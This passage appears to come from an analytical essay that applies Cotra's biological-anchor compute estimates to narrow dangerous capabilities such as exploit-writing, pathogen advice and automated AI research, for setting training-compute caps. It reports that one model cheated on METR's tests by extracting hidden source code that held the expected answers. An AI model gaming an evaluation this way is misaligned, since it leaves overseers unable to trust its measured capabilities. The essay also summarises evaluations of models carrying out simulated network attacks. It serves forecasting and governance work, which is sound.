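A narrow skill may also need a different ratio of F to P than a whole mind does. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which Cotra cites as an exception to her rule, did an enormous amount of calculation with very few learned parameters. Finding a software flaw by trying many possibilities could be similar. If P falls a thousandfold while F stays the same, training compute falls only about 250-fold. A skill that consists mostly of remembered facts might instead need many parameters and little computation on each. It is reasonable to assume that a whole mind has a ratio close to that of existing networks, but for a single skill the ratio must be estimated too.

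### Learning a video game with less than a mouse's brain

Cotra used a smaller brain in a worked example. By 2020, researchers had achieved only limited success with meta-learning, which means training a model so that it can later learn new skills quickly by itself. To find out whether the compute required explained this, Cotra estimated how much would be needed to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does.

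A mouse has about 10^12 synapses so, by the same reasoning as for humans, its brain runs at about 10^12 FLOP per second. Cotra knew of solid evidence that mice learn complex behaviours, but the evidence she knew of for smaller animals was more ambiguous. She therefore assumed a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Because people take several hours to learn a new game well, she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds.

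Data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10

Training compute: 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the result in her draft, which follows from the 3 × 10^9 parameters given in her text. The expression she printed mistakenly uses 10^11 parameters instead, which would give about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price she calls optimistic for 2020, 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost $200 million. She concluded that it was unsurprising nobody had trained such a model, given how little it would be worth.

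The example is the closest thing in Cotra's draft to a retargeted estimate, and the result is far below any of her estimates for transformative AI. Its weak point is the link between the animal and the skill, since mice don't learn video games. Cotra argues that evolution shaped mice to survive and reproduce, so a model of the same size trained only to learn new tasks should be better than a mouse at learning and worse at the other things mice do. That is plausible, but the required size is still a guess. A mouse's brain is evidence about learning in general, but it doesn't show how much larger a model must be to master a game with complicated rules.

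Dangerous capabilities have an even weaker link to animals. Only humans write software or plan experiments, and no species with a smaller brain can do a simpler version of either. An analyst could justify using a mouse, a dog or a chimpanzee as the anchor about equally well. Yet replacing a human brain with a mouse's, which has roughly a thousandth of the synapses, lowers the estimate by more than five orders of magnitude.

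### How large narrow systems turned out to be

Game-playing programs offer a check on model sizes estimated from brains, because people need years to reach professional level at the same games. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota, each have on the order of 10^8 parameters, fewer than a bee's brain has synapses. An analyst reasoning from brains would be unlikely to choose a model this small for a game that requires planning, quick reactions and guesses about an opponent's intentions.

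The whole-brain values would have given far too high an estimate for AlphaStar. According to Cotra, OpenAI's Dota program reached strong play with a horizon of only about two minutes. With that horizon and a model based on a human brain, the formula gives about 8 × 10^32 FLOP. Cotra's figures imply that training AlphaStar took around 10^23 FLOP, almost ten orders of magnitude less.

The formula is much more accurate with the true model size. For 10^8 parameters, it gives about 4.3 × 10^9 data points, which at two minutes each add up to 16,000 years of play. Cotra reports 7,000 years for OpenAI Five, so the estimate is too high by a factor of about two. She reports 400,000 years for AlphaStar, so with the same horizon the estimate is too low by a factor of 25. The relation between model size and data therefore held tolerably well for these two skills, but the human brain was useless as a guide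 to model size, since it suggested a size too large by a factor of three million.

These programs could stay small partly because they could practise so much. A human professional trains for a few years, and AlphaStar used about a hundred thousand times as much experience. Developers could supply it because a game runs on a computer and can be scored automatically. A model can practise attacks on software in much the same way, so a small specialised model could realistically have some cyber capabilities. Laboratory work can't be practised so easily, and a model that advises a novice also needs ordinary language, so AlphaStar's size is poor evidence of how small such a model could be.

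For some biological tasks, there is no brain to compare with. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences, which no animal does by instinct. Epoch AI separates specialised systems like AlphaFold from general protein language models in its data on biology models, and finds that the top general models use about ten times more training compute. An analyst can use this gap to estimate how much compute a narrower design might save in this field, without assuming anything about neurons.

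### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks brain computation is the wrong starting point even for general intelligence. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents his argument through imaginary conversations with forecasters, from the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020. He argues that AI needs less compute as its builders learn more, and that nobody knows how much less. He also argues that the human brain is a single data point about what evolution needed, and that evolution works very differently from engineers.

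His best-known illustration is that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He says people see at once that this comparison is absurd because they know something about how brains and chips each use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation. If they knew more, he expects they would find the comparison based on computation just as absurd.

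He also gives reasons to think machines could manage with less. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a vast number of things at once, whereas a chip can do long chains of steps in sequence. Synapses are noisy, so exact operations such as adding whole numbers take them a lot of computation. He also expected developers to find methods that need less compute before anyone trained a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters the way Cotra describes.

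Karnofsky (2021) argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's estimates work best as a soft upper bound. If training a brain-sized network with existing methods would be enough, a method that needs less compute would only bring the date forward. He would take an analysis based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily with its power consumption, and if insect-like abilities had appeared at roughly an insect's power consumption. He thinks both are true of computation. He also thinks engineers are more likely to match the brain's computational efficiency than its energy efficiency.

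In the comments below Karnofsky's reply, one reader objected that evolution and human research search for intelligence in such different ways that using one to predict the other requires first showing a connection between them. A second reader replied that there is a connection, because deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain. Karnofsky pointed out that one process can need no more compute than another even if the two are very different. This is a fair defence of the bound, but it doesn't establish that the brain's figure is close to what a machine needs.

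Yudkowsky's predictions have a mixed record since then. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, he suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to human size would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-3 with descendants of that design, although they added reinforcement learning and never trained a model of the size Cotra had in mind. His idea that people would find ways to avoid running a whole giant network has held up better. As an example of what might happen, he gave mixture-of-experts models, which divide the work among smaller parts, though he doubted that this technique would lead anywhere. gpt-oss-120B uses it to run about 5 billion parameters at a time.

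Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He concludes that Cotra's framework mostly held up and that her dates were too late chiefly because she underestimated progress in algorithms. He finds that progress came from more compute, as she had assumed, and that no new paradigm overturned the trend. He thinks her anchors fit well with how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. He grants Yudkowsky that timelines turned out shorter than Cotra's, but not because of the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

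A critic on the forum LessWrong disagreed, arguing that the discovery that models do better when they compute for longer before answering was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. The critic also objected to multiplying rough guesses, because a single wildly wrong input makes the product wildly wrong. When the errors are small, some of them cancel. If each of five inputs is wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The critic accepted such estimates for questions like how much good malaria nets do, where no step requires guessing about something entirely unfamiliar.

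Alexander's evidence is more relevant to the trend than to the brain. AI could have improved smoothly with compute whether the relevant size was 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP per second, so the smoothness doesn't confirm 10^15. He acknowledges that his remark about how far AI has to go is subjective. The critic's point about longer computation applies directly to narrow capabilities. A model that works on a problem for ten hours instead of one performs ten times as many operations, but its F and P don't change. If extra working time can make up for a smaller model, the size needed for a skill depends on how much computation is allowed for each attempt, which can't be estimated from the brain.

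Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for a narrow skill than for transformative AI. A transformative model has to do many kinds of work. Machines need much less computation than people for some of it and perhaps more for the rest, so the errors in a brain-based estimate can partly offset each other. With a single skill, nothing offsets the error, which can be huge. A person takes several seconds to add two six-digit numbers, during which the brain performs several times 10^15 FLOP by Carlsmith's central estimate, while a computer needs one operation. Karnofsky's observation about insects doesn't help much here, because it rests on abilities such as vision that evolution improved over hundreds of millions of years, and evolution never selected for finding flaws in software.

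The objection loses this extra force as the capability broadens. An AI that could replace a company's research staff would need most of the abilities that led Cotra to choose a whole brain, so her values for F and P are about as reliable for it as they were for transformative AI. For exploit-writing or advice on pathogens, the whole brain's rate of computation is still probably sufficient, but estimating onset compute requires the size of the smallest model that works. The sizes of existing models that can do part of the task are better evidence about that than any brain is.

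## Horizon length and the duration of dangerous tasks

Two models of the same size can need very different amounts of training compute if one gets feedback on its performance after a second of work and the other only after a year. Cotra's formula represents the time before feedback as the effective horizon length, H. She considered every value from one second to several years plausible for a transformative model, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

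### What effective horizon length measures

Training improves a model through many small changes to its parameters, and H is the average amount of experience needed to tell, with a given confidence, whether one such change helped. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, quotes Cotra's full definition.

A language model learning to predict text gets a score on every token, so its horizon can be as short as one token. A model that learns StarCraft only from wins and losses gets no score until the game ends, and one game may not show which of two versions of the model is better, because the better one can lose through bad luck. Rare, noisy or delayed feedback lengthens the horizon. Rare but important situations also lengthen it, because the model has to process a lot of data before it encounters one.

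The horizon can be much shorter than the task. By Cotra's figures, OpenAI's Dota program had a two-minute horizon, although a typical game takes about 20 minutes. It won largely through fast combat, where feedback comes quickly, but its strategy over the whole game was mediocre.

Cotra divided the possible horizons for a transformative model into three bands:

| Band | Range of H | Median H | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
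|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |

The other 35 percent of the weight went to her other anchors and to the possibility that all of them are too low. Within a band, every tenfold range of H is equally likely. The long band's stated lower end of 8.8 hours looks like a slip, because a band from there to 32 years would have a median of about two months. Starting at 1.7 weeks gives the median of one year and the thousandfold width that she states. The compute medians come from combining whole probability distributions, so they differ somewhat from the product of her central values, which is 2 × 10^32 FLOP for a 32-second horizon.

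### Why transformative AI might need long horizons

Cotra expected short horizons to be enough to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of the labour people do. For a model that answers customer service calls, she guessed that the horizon would be shorter than a call. Much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible sentences, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

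A transformative model is different, in her view, because it has to pick up unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, needs vastly more experience than people do, and it had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use. She doubted that researchers could design a much better learning method by hand and thought they would more likely have to rely on meta-learning.

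Evolution seems to have done something similar. It selected animals partly for how well they learned, over hundreds of millions of generations that each lasted months or years. A dog takes months to learn to guide a blind person, so finding out which of two dogs learns such tasks better would also take months. Cotra inferred that comparing two similar models might take as much experience. She imagined training in which copies of a model compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time, or a model spends years on a theorem before a person judges the result. Fast computers might simulate those years in a few hours, but the training would still require just as much computation.

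She called generation times a "naive" default and listed several ways developers might get by with shorter horizons. How many of these ways are available depends on the capability.

### Which dangerous capabilities need long horizons

The argument from meta-learning applies almost unchanged to automated AI research. An AI that replaces a company's research staff has to learn from results that nobody has seen before, and it may take months to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing. One of Cotra's proposals is to train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a better decision, and then train the model to reach that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much the same way. But research has no rule that determines whether a project was a good idea, as the rules of Go determine who won.

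Long autonomous operations are a mixed case. An attacker who stays inside a company's network for six weeks may learn only at the end that a decision in the first week gave him away. However, H counts the data the model processes, so if his software waits ten days for an administrator to log in, those days add very little to H and use almost no compute. Cotra makes the same point about tasks in which the model acts briefly and the consequences unfold without further action from it.

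Laboratory biology also involves a lot of waiting. A culture that grows for a week may add only minutes to H, but a laboratory can't run the experiment a million times, so developers would run short of data long before they ran short of compute. A model that only advises a novice can learn from faster feedback. It can imitate written procedures, or experts can grade each answer, which makes the horizon roughly the length of an answer. The compute estimate is then much lower, but the experts may approve advice that fails in practice.

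The case for long horizons is weakest for exploiting software flaws. Cotra names security among the fields where some of the work comes in separate episodes, with natural horizons of hours or days. A computer can immediately check whether an exploit works, and a model attacking a known kind of program doesn't have to learn a new trade as a person would.

Automatic checking doesn't guarantee a short horizon, though. Suppose an attempt takes ten subjective minutes and one in a hundred succeeds. The model then works for about 1,000 minutes, or 17 hours, per success, and the failures may reveal little about which changes helped. Developers can get useful feedback sooner by starting with easier flaws or by rewarding partial progress, such as making the target program crash. H therefore depends on the training method as well as the task, and a better method can lower it. Cotra expected H to fall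 over time, and thought horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. An estimate of onset compute should use the shortest horizon that works with the methods available at its stated date.

### Averaging over short and long skills

Most capabilities combine skills with different horizons. An attacker has to write correct code, which gives feedback in seconds, and choose which system to attack, which may not give feedback for days. Cotra describes three views of how the horizons of such skills average out.

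On one view, learning to predict text teaches a model nearly all the concepts it needs, so further training adds little and the average horizon stays short. On another, a fixed share of the training data must come from long tasks. If that share is 1 percent and the tasks last a year, the average horizon is at least three and a half days, even if the rest of the data comes from very short tasks.

The remaining view is that skills learned on short tasks partly transfer to longer ones, so each longer timescale needs less data. Cotra models this with ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), each ten times the last. A fraction q of the data points goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the rest goes to the next, and so on, with the longest taking whatever remains. With q = 0.2, about 13 percent of the data points last 32 years each:

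0.8^9 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 1.34 × 10^8 seconds

Adding the shorter timescales brings the average to 4.4 years. With q = 0.8, only one data point in two million lasts 32 years, yet those few still supply more than half of the average:

0.2^9 × 10^9 + 409 = 512 + 409 = 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes

Raising the fraction q from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers training compute by a factor of 150,000. Nobody knows how to measure q for a real capability, and Cotra doubted whether it makes sense to say what share of a model's capacity goes to each skill.

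The calculation is less sensitive to q if the task's horizon has a natural limit. Suppose no skill needed for a certain kind of exploit has a horizon above 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). Using only the five timescales up to that limit, q = 0.2 gives an average of 70 minutes and q = 0.8 gives 28 seconds, a factor of 150. The limit removes three of the five orders of magnitude from the range, though what remains is still wide for someone setting a compute cap. A narrow target makes H less uncertain if an analyst can say with confidence how long its slowest skill takes to judge, but nobody can give such a limit for automated research.

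### How long a task a finished model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a different kind of horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's task time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

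The figure measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time a model spends on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people in the tests are also new to the project, so someone who already knew the software would need less time. A model's 50% success rate at its horizon length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

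By mid-2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and over 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR considered none of these measurements robust.

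*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. According to figures relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

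Several groups have applied the same method to hacking. In July 2025, Peters (2025) found that the best models succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert six minutes. The research firm Lyptus later put the figure at 3.2 hours, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, calls good evidence that AI is becoming capable at hacking. Lyptus worked with ten security professionals and gave each model a budget of two million tokens, as described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The figure doubled five times between the two studies, which appeared about nine months apart. Each study estimated a doubling time of five to six months, so some of the increase probably comes from differences in the tasks and test conditions.

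*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a stricter success rate of 80 percent and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, far exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure the upper limit of its ability. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for the institute to calculate a horizon.

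The institute also tests whole attacks on simulated company networks. The attacker starts inside the network, which has no active defences. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it completed another simulation that no model had solved before.

### Whether one horizon can stand in for the other

A measured task time horizon is a poor substitute for H, the effective horizon in Cotra's formula. For a model with 3 × 10^11 parameters, a thousandth of Cotra's brain-based size, the formula gives 2.6 × 10^25 training FLOP per second of horizon. A horizon of one working week (144,000 seconds) would therefore take almost 4 × 10^30 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work, but its training took nearly 10^27 FLOP. If it were that size, the formula would put its effective horizon at less than 40 seconds. The comparison is rough, because the model's true size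 isn't public and the formula describes the methods of 2020, but the two horizons differ by a factor of nearly four thousand.

Effective horizon length differs from task duration because it describes how a model is trained, while duration describes what the trained model does. A long task can have a short effective horizon if the model learns short steps from quick feedback and then combines hundreds of them. A short task can also have a long effective horizon. An investor, for example, may need a minute to choose a share and a year to find out whether it was a good choice.

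Even so, task results provide some evidence about H. AI Futures Project argues that models struggle with long tasks because they train mostly on short ones, which are easier to repeat and grade. The gap METR found in November fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. This suggests that AI research has a long-horizon part that much of hacking lacks. The evidence therefore supports assigning AI research a longer horizon than hacking, but it can't be used to estimate either horizon in seconds.

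Task time horizons don't by themselves show when a capability arrives, because nobody knows how long a horizon the capability requires. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports that METR has suggested tens of hours for substantial automation of AI research. GPT-6 Astra is already in that range. AI Futures Project consulted forecasters about the horizon at which AI would match the best human programmers. One gave a range of 16 to 4,000 working hours. Another's range extended to 1,200 years, because he wasn't sure that success on METR's tasks carries over to real work.

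In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander uses METR's results to judge Cotra's horizon-length bands. He points out that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that by February 2026 they were approaching tasks that take a day. He concludes that this rules out the "seconds" anchor, presumably because transformative AI would already have arrived if that anchor were correct.

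Cotra's short-horizon band describes how a transformative model learns, not the tasks it can do. The short-horizon hypothesis is that a model with about 3 × 10^14 parameters would be transformative after training on pieces of experience that each last between one second and 17 minutes. It puts the training requirement at around 10^31 FLOP, about ten thousand times the compute of the largest known training runs, so it predicts that those runs would not have transformed the economy. If anything, the hypothesis has become more plausible now that models whose training still relies heavily on predicting the next token can complete week-long tasks.

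Alexander also doubts that transformative AI needs a horizon of years, since most human projects are shorter than that or can be split into shorter parts. This argument, too, is about the length of tasks. But Cotra proposed a horizon of years because it may take that long to see which of two models learns better, and splitting up projects doesn't make that comparison any quicker.

He adds that the choice of horizon hardly matters to Cotra's forecast. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a model based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date as her full mixture. This is a fair point about dates, because fast growth in compute and better algorithms can make up a difference of a few orders of magnitude in a few years. But a compute cap has to be set at a single number, and the choice of horizon can change that number a great deal.

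### A 32-second horizon and a nine-hour one

The model size Cotra chose for learning video games has 3 × 10^9 parameters and uses 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Her formula requires 6.5 × 10^10 data points to train a model of this size, whether the model gets clear feedback on its work after 32 seconds, the median of her short band, or after nine hours, close to the median of her medium band.

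32 seconds: 10^11 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP

9 hours: 10^11 × 32,400 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The longer horizon multiplies training compute by about a thousand, whatever the model's size. To offset that increase, the model would have to be 46 times smaller, with about 65 million parameters, fewer than AlphaStar has. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a developer could get permission to train the 32-second version as a monitored run, but the nine-hour version would exceed the limit above which training is banned by a factor of about 200.

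## Lifetime, genome and evolution anchors applied to a learned skill

Cotra gives her other three anchors a combined quarter of the weight in her forecast. The lifetime anchor starts from the total computation a brain does while a person grows up, and the evolution anchor from the total done by all animal brains since neurons first evolved, so neither requires her to choose a model size or a horizon. For the genome anchor, she keeps her formula but takes the number of parameters from the size of the human genome. People learn to write exploits and plan experiments, and only the lifetime anchor counts any of the computation done while they learn.

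### The computation in a lifetime

Cotra takes 32 years, or about a billion seconds, as the time an intelligent person needs to reach peak productivity. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second does 10^24 FLOP in that time. She doubts that developers could train a machine with so little compute, so she raises the figure a thousandfold, to a median of 10^27 FLOP. The median becomes 10^28 once she excludes amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She gives the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 percent.

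Cotra in effect calls the factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrary", but she gives four reasons for a large one. Existing models need far more experience than people do. A model less efficient than the brain also takes more compute to train, because it does more computation per second and has more parameters. Human inventions typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts, a wider gap than in the energy they use to run. Finally, babies may be born with a rough grasp of faces, language and physics that a model has to learn.

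The obvious way to apply the lifetime anchor to a skill is to count only the years an expert spends learning it. Ten years at 2,000 working hours a year is 7.2 × 10^7 seconds, in which a brain does about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Cotra's adjustment raises that to 7 × 10^25. The table compares this with other ways of counting.

| Experience counted | Seconds | Brain computation (FLOP) | After the thousandfold adjustment |
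|---|---|---|---|
| Birth to age 32 | 10^9 | 10^24 | 10^27 |
| Birth to age 28, including ten years of training | 8.8 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Birth to age 15 | 4.7 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Ten years of 2,000 hours | 7.2 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^22 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Three years of 2,000 hours | 2.2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^25 |

Each column of the table spans less than two orders of magnitude. People can say roughly how long a profession takes to learn, but the share of the brain a skill uses is much harder to estimate. The adjustment matters more than the length of training, since it moves ten years of training from the monitored band of MIRI's draft treaty to about 70 times the level at which the ban begins.

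Counting only professional training is doubtful because it leaves out what the expert already knew. A trainee security researcher can already read, follow an argument and tell when a plan has failed. If a developer starts with an untrained model, the estimate has to cover those abilities too, and counting from birth brings it almost back to Cotra's original figure. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, still thinks 30 years is "way overkill". In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he points out that the brightest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, though stopping at 15 only halves the total.

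Training a general model already covers much of that upbringing, so for a developer who starts with one, the 7 × 10^22 FLOP might represent only the additional training. That would be just under MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. But a general model's knowledge differs from a trainee's. Its training data includes far more about software than any beginner has read, so it may need much less than ten years' worth of extra training. In laboratory work, it may lack knowledge that every student picks up by handling equipment. Onset compute also includes the compute used to train the general model, so 7 × 10^22 FLOP would be only part of the total.

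### How large the adjustment should be

Cotra chose the factor of a thousand for a model with general competence, and her figures for AlphaStar suggest that it can be far too large for a single skill. If a professional player trains 2,000 hours a year for three years, their brain performs about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. AlphaStar's training took 10^23 FLOP, only about five times as much. Multiplying the player's figure by a thousand would therefore have given an estimate 200 times too high, though still far closer than the one from the whole-brain formula.

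The factor of five comes from two large differences that nearly cancel. AlphaStar played for almost 600,000 times as many hours as the professional, but its training used only about 8 × 10^9 FLOP per second of play, less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's rate. The factor could be very different for a skill that needs a larger model or is harder to practise.

Byrnes argues that the factor could be well below one. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second is already an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's work, so Byrnes thinks Cotra counts human inefficiency twice. He argues by analogy that a computer doing 10^15 FLOP per second might draw 200 kilowatts of power, ten thousand times as much as a brain, but nobody would multiply that figure by another thousand to account for the general inefficiency of human inventions. He also expects programmers who understand the brain's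 methods to find shortcuts. For example, one line of code that computes a sine wave could replace thirty neurons that produce a regular rhythm.

His argument assumes that the brain learns by a method fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually discover it. He says he doesn't fully believe these assumptions. Even if they are right, they don't change the onset compute for 2026 methods, because the brain's method hasn't been discovered yet. But onset compute could later drop suddenly by a large amount.

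Cotra thought the lifetime anchor would most plausibly be right if a small model, using 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, could learn from data points lasting 1 to 10 seconds. She considered both conditions unlikely for transformative AI. They are more plausible for finding software flaws, because the model need not match a whole brain and a computer can check many of its steps. The anchor may well deserve more than 5 percent weight for that capability, even though it is a poor guide to AI that can replace a research staff.

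### The size of the genome

The human genome contains about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of information. For the genome anchor, Cotra uses that number as the parameter count, keeps her 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and sets the horizon at 1 to 32 years. She gives the anchor a weight of 10 percent and reports a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Multiplying her central values gives about ten times that median.

The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that direct the growth of large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and that researchers might find a similarly compact description. Cotra doubted that they could find one soon. A model of this kind would have about 400,000 times fewer parameters than her brain-based model and perform millions of operations with each one, which no ordinary neural network does. She thought the genome was more plausible as a guide to how many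 long-horizon data points an ordinary network needs.

Mouse and human genomes are essentially the same size, so the genome anchor assigns both species the same number of parameters. When Cotra reworked her video-game example with one hour-long data point for each of those parameters, the cost fell from $200 million to between $2 million and $3 million. She thought somebody should already have trained such a model at that price, and considered the lack of one substantial further evidence against the anchor.

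If genome size can't distinguish a mouse from a human, it can't distinguish between humans with different skills, such as a virologist and a violinist. Cotra mentions that a more careful estimate would count only the part of the genome that shapes the relevant features of the brain, but that part would also be the same for both people. Her formula gives about 2 × 10^10 data points whatever the skill. An analyst could still lower the estimate for exploit-writing by assuming a smaller model or a shorter horizon, but the genome provides no basis for either assumption. A short horizon would also remove the reason for using the genome. Epoch AI explains that the anchor makes sense only with long horizons, because it treats training like evolution, in which feedback on a genome is sparse.

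Some animals' abilities do come mostly from their genes. In Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives the example of flies, which can escape a swatter without learning how. Humans spend years acquiring their skills, so Byrnes suggests a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He likens the genome to the code that programmers write to train a model, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained model. The size of the genome then indicates how complicated the training code is, and the parameters that training adjusts correspond to what a person learns. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that an adult brain holds at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, some 17 times the size of the genome.

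His comparison fits dangerous capabilities better than Cotra's because these skills are recent inventions that people learn by study. An estimate of onset compute should not use the genome's 7.5 × 10^8 bytes.

### The computation in evolution

Cotra bases her estimate of the computation performed over evolution on the smallest brains, because tiny animals vastly outnumber large ones. She assumes about 10^21 of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs around 10^4 FLOP per second. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP per second. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds, so the total is 10^41 FLOP. She uses this as the median for the evolution anchor and gives the anchor a weight of 10 percent.

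The evolution anchor gives the same estimate, 10^41 FLOP, for every human skill, so we can't use it to tell whether hacking needs more compute than advice on pathogens. Counting only the last ten million years at Cotra's rate reduces the estimate to about 3 × 10^39 FLOP, but that figure is also the same for every skill.

The evolution anchor might still serve as an upper bound. If 10^41 FLOP is enough to produce a mind like ours, that mind can learn any skill a human can, and the extra 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime of learning is negligible. Cotra estimates a roughly 90 percent chance that this much compute or less would be enough for transformative AI, given 2020 algorithms and suitable data and environments. She notes that evolution did not minimize computation. Populations were probably larger than necessary, and luck often decided which animals survived. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft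 with less computation than evolution used in one second, in her estimate. The upper bound doesn't cover abilities that no person has, such as predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra's estimate is too low because it counts only the computation done by neurons. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, much as training AlphaGo requires keeping track of the board. He doesn't know how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, while a realistic planet could require more computing power than any supercomputer has.

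In the forum discussion of *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor"*, a reader tried to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment. Adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second would barely change Cotra's total, and would be enough to give every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface its own high-end graphics card. But if every worm needed even a modest card of its own, the total would rise to about 10^48 FLOP. The reader doubted that worms matter that much. Sempere questioned whether separate squares could simulate a world in which things move between them.

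*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects these and other revisions. One blogger reached 10^60 FLOP by assuming a simulation of every atom. Ege Erdil reached 10^45 by dividing the energy the Earth receives from the sun by the minimum energy physically required for a computation, after allowing for waste. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that minimum with the energy a human body uses per operation, reasoning that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the planet as a whole does. This lowered the upper bound to about 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. They concede that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so their bound doesn't settle Sempere's objection.

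Observers can exist only where evolution has produced them, so evolution on Earth may be an unusually quick success among a vast number of failures. Erdil estimated that correcting for this could add up to six orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor's compute estimate. He also argued that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years, because the rare, difficult steps probably came earlier.

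*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* points out that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains a generally intelligent one and can be searched efficiently. A developer with 10^41 FLOP would still fail if it searched the wrong set.

The ceiling therefore holds only loosely, and only for a developer who knows what to search. That may be enough to forecast whether transformative AI is possible at all, but it doesn't help set a cap on training, because even Ahuja and Schmidt's lower figure is 16 orders of magnitude above where MIRI's ban begins.

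### Calibrating the lifetime anchor

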